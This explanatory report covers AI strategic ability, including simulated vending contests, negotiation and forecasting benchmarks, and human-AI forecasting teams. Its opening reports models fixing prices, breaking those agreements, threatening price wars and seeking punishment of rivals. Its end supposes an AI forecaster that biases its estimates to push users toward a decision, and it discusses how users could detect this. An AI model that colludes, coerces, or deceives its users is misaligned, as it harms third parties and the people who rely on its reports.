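In Vending-Bench Arena, models compete in the simulated vending business that Andon Labs also uses to test single agents. Each model runs a machine on the same busy street in San Francisco for a simulated year and can email the others, which use human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which the models agreed on prices and then broke their agreements.

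Inc. Russia describes one case in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus charged $2.14 too. Sol then asked the simulation's management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

The price agreement works like a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting the price by a cent reduced Sol's profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64, but could win it all of its rivals' customers. The advantage lasted only until Opus matched the price. Sol gained a day of extra sales, but gave its rivals good reason to distrust it in a game that might have months left.

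Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games, and it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It set itself up as a wholesaler, offered its rivals discounts if they kept their retail prices high, and threatened a price war if they refused. This shows some understanding of what its rivals stood to gain or lose, but not that the strategy was profitable. The $11,182 that Vending Times reports as the highest final balance was Opus's average when it ran a machine alone.

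The models knew they were in a simulation, and according to Inc. Russia, the researchers regard the results as individual observations, too few for a firm comparison of the models. Newer models have behaved differently. Andon Labs ran four games in September 2026 between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time.

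GPT-6 Sol won three of those four games, with an average balance of $10,530. Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. GPT-6 Sol had also earned the most of the three when each ran a machine alone, so it may have won because it was better at running a machine, not at competing with opponents.

### Foresight, reading opponents and persuasion

A model could win these games by planning ahead, predicting its opponent's moves, or persuading its opponent. The prisoner's dilemma tournaments give some evidence on the first two. Models wrote reasons for their moves, and a sample from all seven tournaments combines older and newer models from each company. Google's and OpenAI's models referred to the opponent about equally often, in 77% and 75% of the sampled reasons, but Google's referred to how long the match might last in about 95%, compared with 76% for OpenAI's. The models that adapted better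 paid more attention to the future. However, written reasons may not be what causes a decision, and GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned the future and then ignored it.

Patience also seems to help in bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up about two-thirds of the remaining gains in each round as a buyer and ended with 24% of the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller and got 73%, but it also had the lowest rate of agreement among sellers. A negotiator has to look ahead to be patient successfully, because it must judge whether a better offer is likely to come before the other side walks away.

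Working out what the other side wants matters most when the two sides can trade concessions on several issues. The *PieArena* scaffold kept a record of what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. It raised the combined total that pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved from 80% to 90% of the maximum. GPT-5 hardly improved, perhaps because it already tracked the other side and planned without the scaffold.

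The evidence for skill in persuasion is weaker. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, most of o3's advantage seems to have come from its moves on the board. It appeared diplomatically skilled, staying on good terms with other players while building a large army, but when the researchers removed negotiation, its lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. In the MIT competition, friendly language helped agents reach agreements but didn't get them better terms.

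On this evidence, looking ahead contributes more to winning than fluent talk does, and reading the opponent helps mainly when the two sides want different things. However, none of these experiments was designed to separate the three abilities. With a design like Cicero's, which separates the planner from the writer, researchers could make the writer more persuasive or the planner better, one at a time, and see which change won more games against experienced people. A better planner would probably help more in a long strategy game such as Civilization, where an early mistake may not matter for a hundred turns, than in six rounds of haggling.

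## Whether AI systems are gaining on human organisations

A language model that scores higher than last year's has improved, but it has gained on people only if their scores rose more slowly. Suppose an AI system scores 60 on a planning test and a shipping firm's planners score 70. A year later the AI scores 65, but the planners have better software and score 75, so the gap is still 10 points. Even if the gap closes, AI may stop improving at about the level of the best people. To show that AI has a widening lead, testers would need at least two comparisons in which it is ahead, with a larger lead in the later one.

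| Ability | AI scores rising? | Difference from people closing? | AI lead widening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a few months ahead | Yes | Yes, to a near tie | No |
| Forecasting years ahead | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Puzzle games with hidden rules | Yes | Yes, AI now ahead of typical first-time players | Unknown, as scores are near the maximum |
| Running a simulated business | Yes | Unknown, people far ahead in the one direct test | No |
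| Negotiation | Mixed | Unknown, roughly level with trained students in 2025 | Unknown |
| Wargames | No accepted score for skill | Unknown | Unknown |

Nobody has yet shown that AI has a widening lead in any of these abilities. Forecasting has the longest series of comparisons with skilled people, so it is the best test of whether anyone can predict when AI will catch up or pull ahead.

### How earlier projections turned out

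| Projection | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, October 2025: AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | Probably by July 2026 |
| The same, dataset questions only | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| The same, market questions only | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, February 2026: models pass its community's combined forecast | April 2026 | Still slightly behind in May |
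| Metaculus, February 2026: models pass its Pro Forecasters | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Metaculus forecasters, by July 2026: a bot wins the summer Cup | 15% chance | A bot won |

Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores, which were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. They used the line to judge between the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. On ForecastBench, AI matched top forecasters in less than a year. This fell inside their interval, but the interval was more than two years wide, so the result is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

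The projected date for matching superforecasters on all questions was later than the date for either dataset or market questions alone. This is not necessarily a mistake. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions, but a single system has to do well on both to match superforecasters overall.

The projections did not become more accurate as the date approached. When Bastani and colleagues repeated the exercise in January, they again got November 2026, with a narrower interval. By March the trend line gave a date of about May 2027, but AI systems had probably caught up by July.

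A 15% chance comes true about one time in seven, so the bot's victory in the Cup doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. But Astral Codex Ten reported in November that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One possible explanation is that AI abilities tend to improve together, so underestimating overall progress makes many forecasts wrong at once. Another is that good forecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly in a field that changes this quickly.

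Respondents to a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026 also expected slower progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of those who gave early dates thought the result would mean little. One pointed out that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so a system would eventually pass by luck. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real chance would be lower, because systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together.

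Another superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. In an October article, Harford gave the best AI systems' score as 68.8 and the superforecasters' as 68.9. AI had not yet beaten the superforecasters overall, but the difference was negligible. All three groups' dates will probably prove too late.

### Why a straight line fits badly

A straight-line forecast assumes that scores will keep changing by the same amount each month. In the Metaculus tournaments, such forecasts would have been too low in one case and too high in another. A line fitted to the four results from mid-2024 to mid-2025 falls by 3.5 points a quarter and would have put the bot team about 30 points behind the Pros in spring 2026, when it was 1.25 points behind. A line through the mid-2025 and spring 2026 results rises by about 2 points a month and would have put the bots about 7 points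 ahead in summer. Wilson reports that they were 0.26 points behind.

The series has no comparison with Pros between mid-2025 and January 2026, so the improvement may have been more gradual than it looks. The two results near zero could be the start of a plateau or a pause before AI moves ahead. A third result would not show which unless the difference were large.

Bastani and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt their own trend line. The last part of the gap between language models and superforecasters might be the hardest to close, and superforecasters might improve by using language models. The second is already happening to some extent, since de Neufville says top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If people improve as fast as the systems they use, the gap can stay near zero for years while both get better.

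### From individuals to organisations

An organisation also has private information and authority, which forecasting tournaments don't measure. A shipping firm's port manager, for example, can learn things over lunch with a union official that aren't on any website. Carissa Véliz, a writer on prediction and power whom Harford quotes, observes that the one certain way to predict where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Similarly, a firm that settles with its dockers no longer needs to forecast whether they will strike.

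If the firm gives an AI system its private files and lets it negotiate, the system has these advantages too. Hindustan Times expects that people will still be able to collect information in the real world, while machines will combine more of it than any person could.

Good Judgment gives an example of what people might add in a crisis. It says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders sharply raised their expectations that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company argues that an AI system relying on market prices would have moved with the market. This is plausible, but it is one case chosen by a company that sells human forecasts, and nobody tested today's AI systems on it.

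### Whether people and AI do better together

People generally forecast better with AI help than without it. According to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), a language model assistant made people's forecasts 23% more accurate in a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues. The assistant helped even when the researchers had prompted it to be overconfident. Xu and colleagues note that the study did not establish why the assistant helped. People may have learned something from the model, or they may have thought about the questions for longer.

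An organisation deciding whether to keep its human forecasters needs to compare people working with AI against AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that experiments typically do not show complementarity, where people and AI together outperform either alone.

Whether a weaker forecaster can help a stronger one depends on how similar their mistakes are. Let *a* be the size of the AI's typical error, *h* the size of the person's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased in one direction, giving the person some weight improves on the AI's forecast only if

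*ρ* < *a* / *h*.

If the person's errors are 25% larger than the AI's, *a* / *h* is 0.8, so the person can help as long as the correlation is below 0.8. In a simple average, which gives the person and the AI equal weight, the person helps only if the correlation is below 0.575. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which a model's forecast may add to an existing one, and lets the weights vary with the circumstances.

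Results from Metaculus's spring tournament suggest that skilled people still add a little to the strongest systems, though the estimate is rough. The Pros' and bots' scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points, which is the difference between giving 60% and 72% to what happened. Averaging those two forecasts gives 66%, which scores only 0.4 points better than the average of the two teams' scores. Since the bots trailed by 1.25 points, averaging would have beaten the bots alone by about 1 point a question and scored almost the same as the Pros alone. One point is about the gain from raising a correct forecast from 72% to 72.7%. Weighting the two forecasts better might gain more.

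Less skilled people may add nothing when they forecast with a model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment with 78 adults in Berkeley in 26 teams of three, 14 of which could use one of four language models. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used it to check a guess of their own, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The paper concludes that people's abilities, not the models' benchmark scores, predicted how well people and models did together. But participants chose how to use the model, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning back and forth helps or whether more able people just prefer it.

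*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research which found that AI advice can help each person while harming the group. Averaging forecasts helps a group only to the extent that its members disagree. Suppose that advice improves the members' average score from 0.20 to 0.18 (lower is better) but makes their forecasts more alike, reducing the variance from 0.05 to 0.02. The group's score is the members' average score minus the variance, so it worsens from 0.15 to 0.16. The 2024 study found no such loss of diversity, so the danger probably depends on how people use the advice.

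More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better business results either. The same paper describes a study in which AI support made demand forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered sales. This may be because a shop that orders less throws less away but runs out more often.

### Cheap and fast forecasts

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At the $8 Alexander paid, $10,000 would buy 1,250 AI forecasts.

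At $8 each, AI forecasts make some new methods affordable. To predict what a decision will cause, a forecaster has to separate its effects from those of the circumstances that led to it. Astral Codex Ten suggests forecasting every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which would cost about $8,000 to forecast with an AI system and more than $10 million with people. Nobody has shown how well this method works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

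A firm can also use AI to reduce how often it needs people. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI system answer yes or no separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If all three are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right 78% of the time. This matches a majority vote of three people but needs the second person for only 42% of questions. The researchers tested the method on geopolitical questions, including 422 cases from ForecastBench. Its main drawback for planners is that it turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers, so a 51% forecast counts the same as a 99% one.

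Speed matters less when forecasting takes up a small part of the time needed to make a decision. If a firm takes ten weeks to decide whether to build a port and spends one of them waiting for a forecast, an instant forecast saves only 10% of the time. The firm would gain much more from fast forecasts when routing its ships each day.

The slower human process has other benefits. Harford points out that scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A firm that only buys a number misses these benefits. De Neufville agrees that a single probability is hard to act on, because people also need to know why an event is likely and what would change that. But he thinks AI could help by answering detailed questions about many alternatives, which would take a human team too long.

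### If everyone can use the same AI

If organisations can buy AI systems, the strategic gap between the two may stay small however good the systems become. A firm can give its AI the tasks that AI does better and keep its people on the rest, so a rival AI system would have few advantages the firm could not also buy. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting similarly compares AI mainly with teams of people who have tools.

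Access to AI forecasting is already fairly wide. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that people can use to forecast almost any question. Competition also reduces early leads. The Preseen developer who made almost $2 million on Kalshi told Astral Codex Ten that a repeat was impossible, because they had already made the easy money with their AI and other people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

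But access is not equal. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems in research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on it, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer it submitted. A government that can't use American companies' models, or won't trust them with its secrets, might have to settle for something like the Kimi system. The gap may be smaller in forecasting, where hobbyists have built some of the best bots, though usually on large companies' models.

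Organisations may also fail to use the AI forecasts they can buy. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects well-run businesses to consult AI forecasters before starting a new product line, but he is pessimistic about politics because governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports. He admits to resisting AI forecasts himself. He asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He kept hoping for one because he thought the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, but any organisation could use the same reason to dismiss a forecast it dislikes.

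The most serious objection to wider access is that AI systems may have aims that differ from their users'. Alexander sees it as an advantage that AI forecasters, unlike traders on prediction markets, are not after the user's money. But if a system did have aims of its own, wider access would make organisations more dependent on it instead of protecting them.

Users could catch some of this by checking forecasts against outcomes. Suppose a system forecasts 60% whenever the true chance is 50%, to push its user towards a certain decision. The user would need about 100 resolved questions just to have a one-in-two chance of detecting the bias. A shipping firm could collect that many in a few months of daily routing. A government might ask only a handful of questions important enough for the answers to be worth distorting, and some of those would take years to resolve. The government could also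 ask a second company's system, but that would help only if the two systems did not share the bias.
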